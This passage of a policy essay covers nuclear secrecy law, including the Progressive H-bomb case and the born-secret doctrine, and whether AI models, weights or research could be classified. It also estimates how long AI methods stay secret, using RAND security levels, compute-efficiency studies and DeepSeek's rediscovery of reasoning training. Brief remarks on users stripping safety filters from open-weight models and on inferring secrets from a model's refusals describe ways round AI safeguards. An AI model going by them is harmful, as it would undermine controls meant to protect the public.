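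A warning helps only if other governments can agree on a response. The IAEA found North Korea in breach of its obligations in 1994, twelve years before its first nuclear test, and found Iran in breach in 2005. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its centrifuges and to let inspectors monitor the production of their parts. By late February 2026, after military attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency could no longer verify whether Iran had suspended all enrichment, according to The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again two days later (IAEA, 2026).

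Kemp named Iran and North Korea among the difficult cases, because isolated states have less to lose by building a bomb. His advice is most useful before a government decides to build one. After that, outsiders may have to offer security or wealth they would rather not give, and may also have to convince the government that they will keep their promises.

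## Laws that make independently derived knowledge secret

The Restricted Data category of the US Atomic Energy Acts covers even a private citizen who works out part of a weapon design and wants to publish it, because it makes such knowledge "born secret". Inspections, sanctions and security guarantees don't address this problem, since they are aimed at governments. Mark and Scher find only one case, *United States v. Progressive* in 1979, in which a court directly addressed the born-secret doctrine.

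### An amateur looks for the hydrogen bomb secret

In April 1978 Sam Day, an editor at *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, debated an official of the Department of Energy, which ran the American weapons programme. Afterwards Day said he would like to tour the weapons factories, and to his surprise the official agreed. According to Lueders's *The H-Bomb Case Revisited*, Day gave the assignment to Howard Morland, a former Air Force pilot and anti-nuclear activist. Morland thought the remaining secrets about the hydrogen bomb gave officials a pretext for keeping the public ignorant about nuclear weapons, and he set out to find the most closely guarded one.

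Morland had taken a few science courses at college. He toured the plants, read public sources and interviewed scientists who did not suspect what he was putting together. A Christian Science Monitor review of his later book quotes him calling himself "an amateur atom spy". The government never alleged that he had seen classified documents or stolen anything. Still, his rediscovery was not fully independent, because he talked to the kind of experts that the Livermore experiment had kept away from its young physicists.

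On 27 February 1979 Day sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Two days later the department's lawyer telephoned to say that the article contained Restricted Data. At a meeting on 2 March, officials offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could be published. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, said he was "incredulous" that a writer with Morland's background could so easily have found such an important secret. President Carter wrote "Good move, proceed" on a memo about blocking publication. The magazine announced that it would publish unless a court stopped it, and on 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication.

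### The argument about combination

Both sides agreed that some of the article's contents were already public. The magazine argued that any diligent reader could find the rest and that other countries already had it or could get it. The government replied that the danger lay in ideas "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". It also said that anything in the article that Morland had worked out himself was secret, because Congress had meant such information to be "classified at birth".

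*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) describes a precedent the magazine relied on. Before the United States entered the Second World War, a man named Heine collected facts about the American aircraft industry from magazines, catalogues, trade fairs and conversations, and sent condensed reports to Germany. An appeals court noted in 1945 that anyone willing to take the trouble could have found all of it lawfully. The magazine could argue that if collecting public facts for Nazi Germany was not espionage, collecting them for American readers should not be a crime.

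On 26 March, Warren sided with the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. He wrote that the article contained ideas vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources. Hans Bethe, who had written the secret history of the American hydrogen bomb, had told the court much the same in an affidavit. Warren also gave weight to the skill needed to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. He mentioned G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Few other readers could have made that calculation, although it required no secret documents.

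Warren thought the article could save a medium-sized country time by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb also takes large industry and many skilled people. He answered the argument that other countries would get the bomb eventually by saying that time can matter a great deal in history.

The Supreme Court had refused in 1971 to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case because the papers were historical, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no statute like the Atomic Energy Act applied. He also cited a "disparity of risk" between the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that, whereas wrongly allowing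 publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

This argument is too broad, because it can justify silencing anyone who writes about a terrible enough weapon, however small the chance that the writing helps somebody build one. The standard Warren took from the Pentagon Papers case was stricter, requiring that publication would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Warren declared that the government had met it, but his factual findings were mostly about what the article "could" do. In *Born Classified, Born Free*, Soifer compares Warren's reasoning to a test from the First World War, under which courts punished speech for its supposed tendency to cause harm. Soifer, a law professor, had worked on the case for the American Civil Liberties Union, which supported the magazine.

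Warren was right, however, that an idea can save time, as the British hint did for the French weapon designers. But the idea in the magazine article would mainly have helped a country that already had atomic bombs, and in 1979 only a handful of countries had them, or were close to having them, but lacked a hydrogen bomb. A foreign government would have had even less reason to trust the article's amateur author than the French had to trust Carayol, unless someone who knew the secret vouched for him.

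### How the secret came out

Warren had offered to appoint five mediators, including weapons scientists and journalists, to help the two sides agree on cuts to the article. The magazine refused, so he issued the injunction. The secret then began to come out through other sources, including the government's own files.

In April four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn that the government's public affidavits had disclosed exactly what it was trying to hide. The Department of Energy classified their letter. A volunteer for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had declassified it by mistake. That report and a related one had been available for more than a year, and the government conceded that one of them revealed the secret.

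In June, Judge Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin refused the magazine's request to lift the injunction in a second opinion. He held that releasing the reports by mistake had not put them in the public domain, although he could not tell whether foreign agents had read them. He considered articles that others had published since March too vague and speculative to count. He also quoted an earlier ruling that readers discount information from uncertain sources but believe an official in a position to know.

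In September the *Madison Press Connection*, a newspaper with a circulation of about 11,000, published a special edition containing a letter to a senator from Charles Hansen, a private citizen. The letter set out the key principles of the hydrogen bomb and included a crude diagram, according to Time's *Printing atomic "secrets"*. The next day the Justice Department dropped its efforts to restrain *The Progressive* and a student newspaper at Berkeley, as The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported. The magazine, which had been under court order for more than six months, printed Morland's article in November.

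According to a press report of the time, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, energy officials cared less about prosecuting the newspaper than about finding whoever had leaked to Hansen. They suspected that the information came from secret filings the government had prepared for the *Progressive* case.

### Why enforcement can confirm a secret

The ruling that Warren quoted in June also shows the problem with suing. Morland's article was an amateur's guess, and a foreign designer who read it would not have known whether to believe it. When the government went to court in March 1979 with affidavits from cabinet members, it told every such reader that the guess was good.

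The government had not reacted to earlier guesses. The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan* counts more than 25 publications and broadcasts that had stated at least one of the disputed ideas without facing legal action. That silence protected the secret fairly well, because readers could not tell which accounts were accurate. The Atomic Energy Commission had adopted its "no comment" policy in the 1940s for the same reason. The Argonne physicists later argued that officials should have ignored the article, and that by fighting it they had released further facts that no outsider could have deduced.

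But a government that always stays silent never uses the law. Prosecutors usually avoid trials because, as Robert Litt, the chief lawyer for the American intelligence agencies, says in a remark quoted by Mark and Scher, a public trial risks "confirming or revealing even more classified information". Agencies therefore prefer to punish leaks internally, for example by withdrawing a security clearance. When prosecutors do bring charges over nuclear secrets, they tend to use the espionage laws. Ben-Ami Kadish was arrested in 2008 for passing about 150 documents to an Israeli agent. Some of the documents contained Restricted Data, but prosecutors still charged him under the espionage laws.

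These methods work against employees who have signed agreements and spies who have dealt with a foreign power, but not against someone who rediscovers the information independently and has no clearance to lose and no foreign contact. The born-secret doctrine is meant for such people, but the government finds it hardest to use against them.

### What the case left open

The government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled, so no higher court has decided whether Congress can make a private person's own ideas secret. Warren's opinion does not bind other courts. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, he did not expressly address the born-secret doctrine, though he arguably accepted it by implication.

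Several narrower questions also remain. The Act forbids anyone to communicate Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, but it does not mention publication. Legal scholars searched the Act's history and found nothing to show whether Congress had meant to include publication. It is also unclear when a secret has leaked so widely that the law no longer protects it, or how a citizen could know in advance which ideas are secret. On appeal, the government went further and argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, does not cover technical information of this kind, but no court ruled on that argument.

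Under the doctrine, officials treated the passages that Morland had underlined in his old physics textbook as secret. Lawyers with clearances could not tell uncleared colleagues which of their own statements were classified. The law still stands, and disputes continue. The Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015) describes a more recent one.

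The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a much less publicised American law, also makes private ideas secret. A defence agency can have the Patent Office suppress a patent application if the agency's head thinks disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". Between 4,100 and 5,100 secrecy orders were in force at any time during the 1960s and 1970s. The House committee found in 1980 that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified or tested the Act against the First Amendment. Inventors had filed only 29 claims for compensation since 1945.

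The Act probably causes less conflict because it leaves inventors a choice. Anyone who applies for a patent risks a secrecy order, but the Act does not stop an inventor from skipping the patent and publishing. The government also learns of the invention privately, before publication, and can act without drawing attention to it.

### Could an AI model be born secret?

Restricted Data is secret no matter who produced it, so Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the law may also apply to AI models. If a model gave someone instructions for a nuclear weapon, its output could be Restricted Data even if the model had learned only from public sources. Language models routinely combine scattered public facts, which is what the government accused Morland of doing.

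Zhang and Henderson distinguish between closed models, which a company runs on its own computers, and open models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download. A company can filter what a closed model tells its users, so perhaps only particular outputs would be secret. With an open model, users can remove or avoid the filters. If they could then retrieve nuclear secrets from it, the weights themselves might have been born secret when training put the information there. Publishing them would then be an irreversible violation.

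A developer would break the law only if it had reason to believe that the information would injure the United States or help another country. Zhang and Henderson think this might be easy to show, since Warren seems to have taken it for granted once he decided that Morland's article was dangerous. The government could also cite developers' published warnings that their models might help people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. This would perversely put a company that tested its models and reported the results honestly in more legal danger than one that never tested them.

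Their forecast that developers would probably be liable rests heavily on one trial judge's opinion in a case the government abandoned. But the government could have an effect without winning a final judgment. It can subpoena information and seek an injunction before anything has happened, and few companies would release a model under that threat.

Compliance would also be difficult, because a company cannot check its model against secrets it is not allowed to know. Officials would have to run or supervise the tests. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and set up a regular process for this, because smaller developers lack the informal contacts that large ones have. If a filtered model discussed wrong designs freely but refused to discuss the right one, users could infer the secret from its refusals, much as Flerov inferred secret work from missing journal articles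 in 1942. A model that refused the whole subject would reveal less, but it would also turn away students and historians.

At the end of their article, Zhang and Henderson doubt whether restricting information is the right approach at all. They suggest that if ordinary people have access to a model that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate on later steps towards a weapon. When they wrote, models were approaching the level of an undergraduate physicist, which current models have long since passed. Their advice is good for nuclear weapons, since the later steps include getting fissile material, but it is less useful where the remaining steps are cheap.

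### Classifying AI research

Zhang and Henderson ask about nuclear secrets that a model might reveal. Mark and Scher set out a more ambitious proposal, describing how Congress could follow the Atomic Energy Act and let agencies classify dangerous kinds of research on AI itself, including work done outside government. Researchers could publish their findings only after the government had declassified them. A separate licensing system would control which finished models companies could release. Mark and Scher compare computer chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science.

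Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a new law, because no agency has this power. A president might try to use the Defense Production Act, but that law is for securing supplies the country needs, and courts would probably not let an agency use it to suppress research. The new agency would have to work unusually fast. Ordinary reviews and public comment can take many months, and approval to collect information from companies can take another 208 days, so the agency's rules could be out of date before they came into force. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from much of this procedure, which would also remove some of the usual checks on a censor.

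The First Amendment is the larger obstacle. Courts presume that banning a publication in advance is unconstitutional. The government can classify a paper, but to stop someone from printing it, it must convince a judge that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979, everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. Mark and Scher, writing in 2025, thought that judges had not yet seen a comparable demonstration of AI's dangers and that courts might find those dangers too speculative to justify a ban.

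They draw on *Bernstein v. United States* to work out which parts of AI the First Amendment covers. In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper about Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, along with its source code, the version that programmers write and read. The State Department said he needed an arms export licence, so, like Morland, he would have needed permission to publish his own ideas. Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a federal court in California agreed that source code is speech. An appeals court later declined to say the same of object code, the version that only a machine reads.

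*Bernstein* does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. The government lifted most of its controls on encryption software in 2000. That year another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but added that judges should also consider what the code does. Courts have since upheld many restrictions on software because of its function. In 2008, for example, a court in Arizona rejected the argument that "code is speech" from an engineer charged with illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactors.

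Mark and Scher apply this reasoning to AI as follows.

| What the law would restrict | Likely treatment under the First Amendment |
|---|---|
| Publishing academic AI research | Protected, so a ban would need proof of direct, immediate and irreparable damage |
| Publishing a company's AI research | Probably protected, perhaps less strongly |
| Publishing training algorithms | Probably protected, because people read and discuss them |
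| Releasing model weights | Probably not protected, because they instruct a machine, like object code |
| Releasing a model without a licence | Probably open to regulation if decisions are prompt, follow clear standards and can go to court |

If they are right, the government has the most freedom to restrict finished models and the least to restrict ideas. It has already restricted models by other means. In June 2026, the Commerce Department reportedly used export controls to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, according to the America First Policy Institute.

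### The case for such a law

The best argument for classifying some AI research is that a few rare results could be catastrophic. Most discoveries do far more good than harm, and a sensible law would leave them alone. But if one paper in many thousands showed how to do something terrible with ordinary equipment, rather than with anything like the uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, lack of knowledge would be the last barrier. Delaying the paper's spread might then be very valuable, since even a year would give others time to prepare a defence. A judge or agency can also release a paper later if secrecy proves to be a mistake, but nobody can withdraw one that thousands of people have copied.

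Voluntary restraint is not enough for such cases, because one person can defeat it, as Joliot did in 1939. A law can bind a person who refuses, at least within one country. In 1979 the Federation of American Scientists told Warren that genetic engineering might one day produce means of destruction that nobody ought to publish, but it thought the parties should settle such conflicts out of court.

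### The case against it

The strongest objection to a similar law for AI is that nobody has drawn a usable boundary around dangerous research. The Atomic Energy Act lists its subjects, such as the design of atomic weapons, but officials still classified parts of a textbook. A method that makes AI models cheaper or more capable can help a hospital as well as an attacker, and its inventor may not know which uses will matter. A law narrow enough to leave most of the field alone would therefore miss much of what its supporters fear.

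Uncertainty about what is secret would especially harm safety research. People who look for dangerous abilities in a model, or for ways around its safeguards, have to describe what they find so that others can fix it. If such findings were born secret, a researcher could break the law before any official told her they were secret. The *Progressive* case would give her reason not to ask. When the magazine asked the government to check its article, the government took it to court, and when the Argonne physicists wrote to warn a senator, the government classified their letter. Two scientists active in the case later had trouble with their security clearances, one after publishing articles and the other after speaking to a commission on reforming classification. Both suspected that the department wanted to intimidate them.

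An American law could also do little to restrain researchers in other countries. If they were about to find the same result, silencing Americans would delay its spread very little. Mark and Scher add that people can do AI research on personal computers and share it instantly, and they concede that enforcement would be hard. Their example of a modern leak is Jack Teixeira, who posted top-secret military documents in online chat rooms even though he was already subject to the strict rules that the proposal would extend to civilians.

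The case for delay is therefore strongest for a specific result that clearly describes a way to cause mass death and that few people elsewhere are close to finding. An agency could ask a court, in a closed hearing, to delay publication of such a paper for a fixed period without declaring a whole subject secret. The request would still risk confirming that the paper was right. The case is much weaker for general advances in AI, and it depends on how long a method would stay secret if its discoverers kept quiet.

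## How long AI research methods stay secret

A law that delayed the publication of AI research would be useful only until the method leaked or somebody else found it or a better one. Nobody has directly measured how long that takes, but there is evidence on how easily methods leak, how much they are worth and how far other developers trail the leaders.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than files

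*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. It might be a new model architecture, a better way of cleaning training data, or a trick for running a finished model on fewer chips. The definition excludes the chips, the raw data, the model weights and anything already public.

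Four properties affect how hard an insight is to guard. Size matters because one person can memorise a short idea but not a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. Access is the number of people who need the insight for their work. Medium is where it exists, such as in code, in slides or only in a few researchers' heads. Observability is how much outsiders can infer from the finished product. Two other properties affect how much a thief would want the insight. Transferability is how well it works in other models and on other hardware. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before others find it or something better replaces it, which can be weeks or years.

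Model weights are easier to protect than research methods because they are a file. A company can keep the file on a few servers and forbid copies on laptops, but it can't confine an insight that its staff discuss every day and use in their code. Even the most valuable insights can be small. Experts at a RAND workshop said that the attention mechanism in the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They also thought it valuable to know what does not work, which is even easier to pass on.

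A thief can use a stolen research insight in every later model, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. The thief can run the weights at once but needs chips, data and capable engineers before using the insight, much as a bomb design is useless without fissile material.

### What the security levels would demand

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an attacker could obtain an insight and set out five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

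| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their rough means | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic monitoring of computers and networks |
| 2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Encrypted devices, staff training, sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Codenamed compartments, monitoring of staff, no personal devices |
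| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated networks, two-person access, travel rules, shielded rooms |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Security clearances, no remote work, living quarters on site |

To show how the levels would change daily work, they imagine a Dr Chen, who chooses training data at an AI company. She needs to know how the choice of data affects another team's secret training recipe. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 3, an authorised researcher writes a version that leaves out the techniques, and a monitoring system logs the transfer. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, and software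 marks any document that Dr Chen bases on the information. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical material, and two people watch as the answer comes back on a physical storage device.

Researchers constantly ask questions that once took minutes to answer and could easily take days at level 5. They often need to combine ideas from several areas, but at level 5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Level 4 already bans AI coding assistants that do not run locally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top two levels to reshape how a company operates, but they do not estimate how much research would slow down. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that the burden would be heavy but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. Only one of the twenty was consulted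 as a specialist in AI research, so the group was better placed to judge the security than the lost research.

If level 5 slowed a company's research by a fifth, the company would lose about 2.4 months of progress a year. It would keep its lead only if secrecy slowed its rivals at least as much.

Less extreme measures offer a better trade-off. The experts rated several attacks as feasible even for amateurs, including those that use exposed passwords, badly configured systems or former employees. A company can reduce those risks at level 2 without much disruption. But the experts worried most about people, and better software will not stop an employee from revealing too much at a conference.

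### What a secret method is worth

The training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) that language models needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to an estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of nearly three each year. Leading developers also increased the compute they used roughly fivefold a year, so the two trends together had the same effect as increasing compute about 14-fold a year.

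These rates give a rough price for a secret in months. Suppose that a company's secret method cuts the compute it needs by a factor *k*. A rival that never learns the method, but keeps up with both trends, reaches the same performance after about

12 × ln *k* / ln 14 months.

A method that halves the compute needed therefore gives a lead of about three months, and one that cuts it tenfold gives a lead of about ten months. A rival with less money or fewer chips would take longer to catch up.

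Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, a study from MIT, tried to separate secret methods from shared ones and from sheer compute. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted the equation

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(*c*) + δ + ν + ε.

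Here *y* is the share of questions a model got right, corrected for guessing, and *c* is its training compute. δ is the same for every model released in a given period, so it captures progress that developers shared. ν is the same for every model from a given developer, so it captures that company's lasting advantage, or "secret sauce". ε is the remainder specific to each model.

The estimate of β was 0.79, which means that, other things equal, ten times as much compute would raise a model's score from 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. Dividing another term by β converts it to an equivalent increase in compute, in powers of ten. For the last period δ was 0.69, and 10 to the power 0.69/0.79 is about 7.5. A developer in early 2023 would therefore have needed about 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to get the same score. The compute needed fell about 3.5-fold a year, close to the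 older estimate.

The next table shows how much each term contributed to two changes, in the units of the left side of the equation. The first is the rise in the best score, from 30 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 85 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The second is the difference between an early model that scored just over 15 per cent and a much smaller one that scored slightly higher.

| Source of the change | Best models | Smallest models above 15 per cent |
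|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of frontier models, the most capable of their time, to compute. The compute used for the best model grew almost 5,000-fold. Across all 809 models, however, compute accounts for only 32 per cent of the differences in performance.

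Better methods mattered much more below the frontier. The compute needed to pass 15 per cent fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Shared progress and company advantages contributed about equally to the 50-fold reduction. Keeping a method secret may therefore do more to keep last year's abilities expensive than to stop a well-funded rival from reaching the frontier. That could still help if those abilities are dangerous and the people who might misuse them have little money.

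The most efficient developers, Nvidia and Microsoft, got as much from their compute as small developers would have got from an estimated 60 times as much. The estimates are weakest for some of the companies whose secrets matter most. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had estimated advantages of roughly 9 to 13 times, but the margins of error are so wide that the true advantage could be nothing. DeepSeek, the Chinese company famous for its efficiency, had the smallest estimated advantage of the ten major developers, at 2.3 times. These estimates also include the effects of good data and the use of larger models as teachers, neither of which is quite a secret idea.

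Efficiency also varied among models from the same company. After allowing for release date, those near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. A company presumably knows its own secrets each time it trains a model, so much of this variation must come from specialisation, experiment or luck.

The study has other weaknesses. For closed models, the compute figures are outside estimates, and the one for GPT-4.5 looks high. It is about eight times the figure that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives for Grok 4, a later model from xAI. Epoch AI calls that figure speculative, however. If the GPT-4.5 estimate were ten times too high, the contribution of compute in the table would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1, but it would still be the largest. Some of the progress that the equation attributes to compute also depended on methods, since nobody could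 use 5,000 times as much compute without learning how to train across huge numbers of chips.

The more serious problem is that the data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost all of the shared gain had appeared by June 2024, the end of the middle period. Later progress may have been mainly in reasoning, or companies may have kept it secret. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models as a check, compute mattered less at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor.

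### How far ahead the leaders are

Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, tried to estimate how much insiders know. Buck, who often talks to company researchers, guessed that seeing 2.5 months into the future would teach him as much as a job at a leading AI company. The company staff he asked gave a similar answer. This estimate is a judgement about information useful for making AI safe, and a competitor who wanted training recipes might value the same access much more highly.

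Buck and Anders think companies now have few large algorithmic secrets. Leaks are one reason, and researchers occasionally tell Buck things that sound like important proprietary information. Companies also arrive at the same results. Before Google DeepMind published its "Chinchilla" finding, that developers should train on more data for a given amount of compute, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew it. They may have discovered it independently, although staff and gossip also move between these companies.

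Outsiders can measure how long other developers take to match the leaders' abilities. Most of these comparisons use open models, the best of which are Chinese. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives several estimates. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, as in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a British government estimate. *How far behind are open models?* and *How far behind is open-source AI?* are independent analyses.

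| Source | What it compared with the leading models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open models, October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Open models, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Open models in cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 overall, 4 in cyber tasks |
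| The Decoder | Open models, British estimate, 2026 | 4 to 7 (6 to 10 in early 2025) |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models | 8 to 10 on private tests, 4 to 6 on public ones |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 |

Most of these figures fall between three and eight months, but they depend heavily on the test. The same DeepSeek model was eight months behind in CAISI's evaluation and about two months behind on another index. Developers can prepare for public tests, even unintentionally, so the longer lags on private tests are probably more accurate. The lag also depends on how it is calculated. Epoch AI's four-month lag for early 2026 corresponded to a gap of 8 points on its index. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months.

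A small difference in AI models' scores can represent several months of work, though readers of the news could easily get a different impression. In April 2026 Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported a difference of only 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models. In July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that the model beat the best American ones at one kind of coding, but a government assessment, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), put Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks.

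The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in cyber abilities. Its main example was a Chinese open model that reportedly matched an American one from five months earlier. That gap is only one to two months shorter than the six to seven months Epoch AI had estimated in October, so the disagreement is smaller than the committees' wording suggests.

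These lags can be longer or shorter than the time a method stays secret. A developer may know a method and still be late because it lacks chips. It may also catch up without knowing the method, through distillation (training one AI model on the outputs of another). Buck and Anders suspect that distillation contributes a good deal to the performance of open models, so their developers may be further behind in methods than the models' scores suggest. The lags are also counted from a model's release. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, so its staff were ahead for longer than the public record shows.

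In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a follower's speed as its own research plus a fixed fraction of the gap between it and the leader, because a follower that is further behind has more to learn from others. With a six-month lag, 81 per cent of the follower's early progress comes from what it learns from others. If that were true of real developers, a leader that stopped all leaks, publications and copying could slow its rivals dramatically. But nobody has measured the real share. Gan chose his inputs to illustrate a scenario, and the 81 per cent follows from an assumption that the follower would need twelve months to catch a leader that stopped advancing.

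### DeepSeek and the reasoning model

In 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, and two students at Brown University trained a copy within about six months. But OpenAI had described how GPT-2 worked. Its reasoning model o1 is a better test of how long a method stays secret, because OpenAI kept the method behind o1 to itself.

According to Buck and Anders, OpenAI had an early version of o1, called Q*, by November 2023 and kept its abilities secret for about ten months. On 12 September 2024 it released o1-preview and o1-mini, which wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering and did much better than earlier models in some areas. OpenAI did not publish the training recipe and showed users only summaries of the reasoning.

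In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's, with a paper describing its training. The method was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The method became public about fourteen months after the first reports of Q*, but only four months after OpenAI showed that it worked.

The secret was valuable. After the first reasoning models appeared, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason. DeepSeek's models also suggest this. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek V3, the December 2024 model on which the company built R1, almost ten months behind the leaders. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, a month later. The two analyses use different tests, so the jump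 may have been a little smaller, but DeepSeek could not have made it in a month by adding compute alone.

OpenAI's release showed every other developer that long reasoning was worth the effort, and roughly what the result looked like. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the concept of reasoning models as their example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. In the rediscovery model used earlier for the hydrogen bomb, such a demonstration shortens how long a secret lasts. The ten months before the release and the four months after it fit that pattern, although one case cannot establish it. DeepSeek may also have started before September 2024.

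Researchers had also already published much of the method, including ways of getting models to reason step by step and of improving them with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek still had to find a combination that worked at scale, which was an achievement. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew the method. If so, even the people who held the secret thought the idea was obvious.

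Distillation could explain part of R1's performance. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. The Decoder reports that a White House adviser has accused Moonshot of doing this to Anthropic. This is evidence of a common practice, but it does not establish whether R1 was trained on such outputs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list distillation from reasoning models among the techniques behind DeepSeek's success, but a company can distil from its own models as well as a competitor's.

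Distillation is a poor explanation for how DeepSeek found the method. A developer that copies a model's answers gets a model that gives similar answers, but doesn't learn how the first developer produced them. OpenAI hid the full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it from users' screens. DeepSeek also published a recipe that other people could try, which it could hardly have done if it had only copied outputs. Most likely, it rediscovered the main idea after seeing that the idea worked, and perhaps used outputs from American models to improve its own. That help would make it harder to tell how fast DeepSeek could have gone alone, just as espionage does for the first Soviet bomb.

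The method DeepSeek published may differ from OpenAI's in some details. Buck and Anders still wish they knew more about how companies train their best reasoning models. The broad idea behind a method can become public while the refinements that make it work best stay secret for longer.

DeepSeek said that its figure of about $5.6 million covered only the final training run of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it as the cost of a frontier model. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million and its capital spending on servers at around $1.6 billion. Those totals shouldn't all be charged to one model either, because DeepSeek used the machines for other work too. But someone looking for an unknown method has to pay for failed experiments as well as for a final run like V3's, which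 DeepSeek already knew how to do.

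## When AI systems do the rediscovering

AI systems can now do much of the trial and error needed to find an unknown method, which shortens the time the method stays secret. More groups can search, because those that could never have hired a team of specialists can run a model instead. Each search is also faster, because one model can read more of the literature than any person and pursue many approaches at once.

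### What a tenfold speed-up does

In the model used earlier for the hydrogen bomb, four outside groups each find the secret at a rate of 0.05 a year, so the secret lasts five years on average if nothing leaks. If AI made each group ten times as fast, the combined rate would rise from 0.2 to 2 a year, and the average would fall to six months. Twice as many groups working five times as fast would have the same effect.

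| Situation | Original rate | Ten times the rate |
|---|---|---|
| No existence proof, no leaks | 5 years | 6 months |
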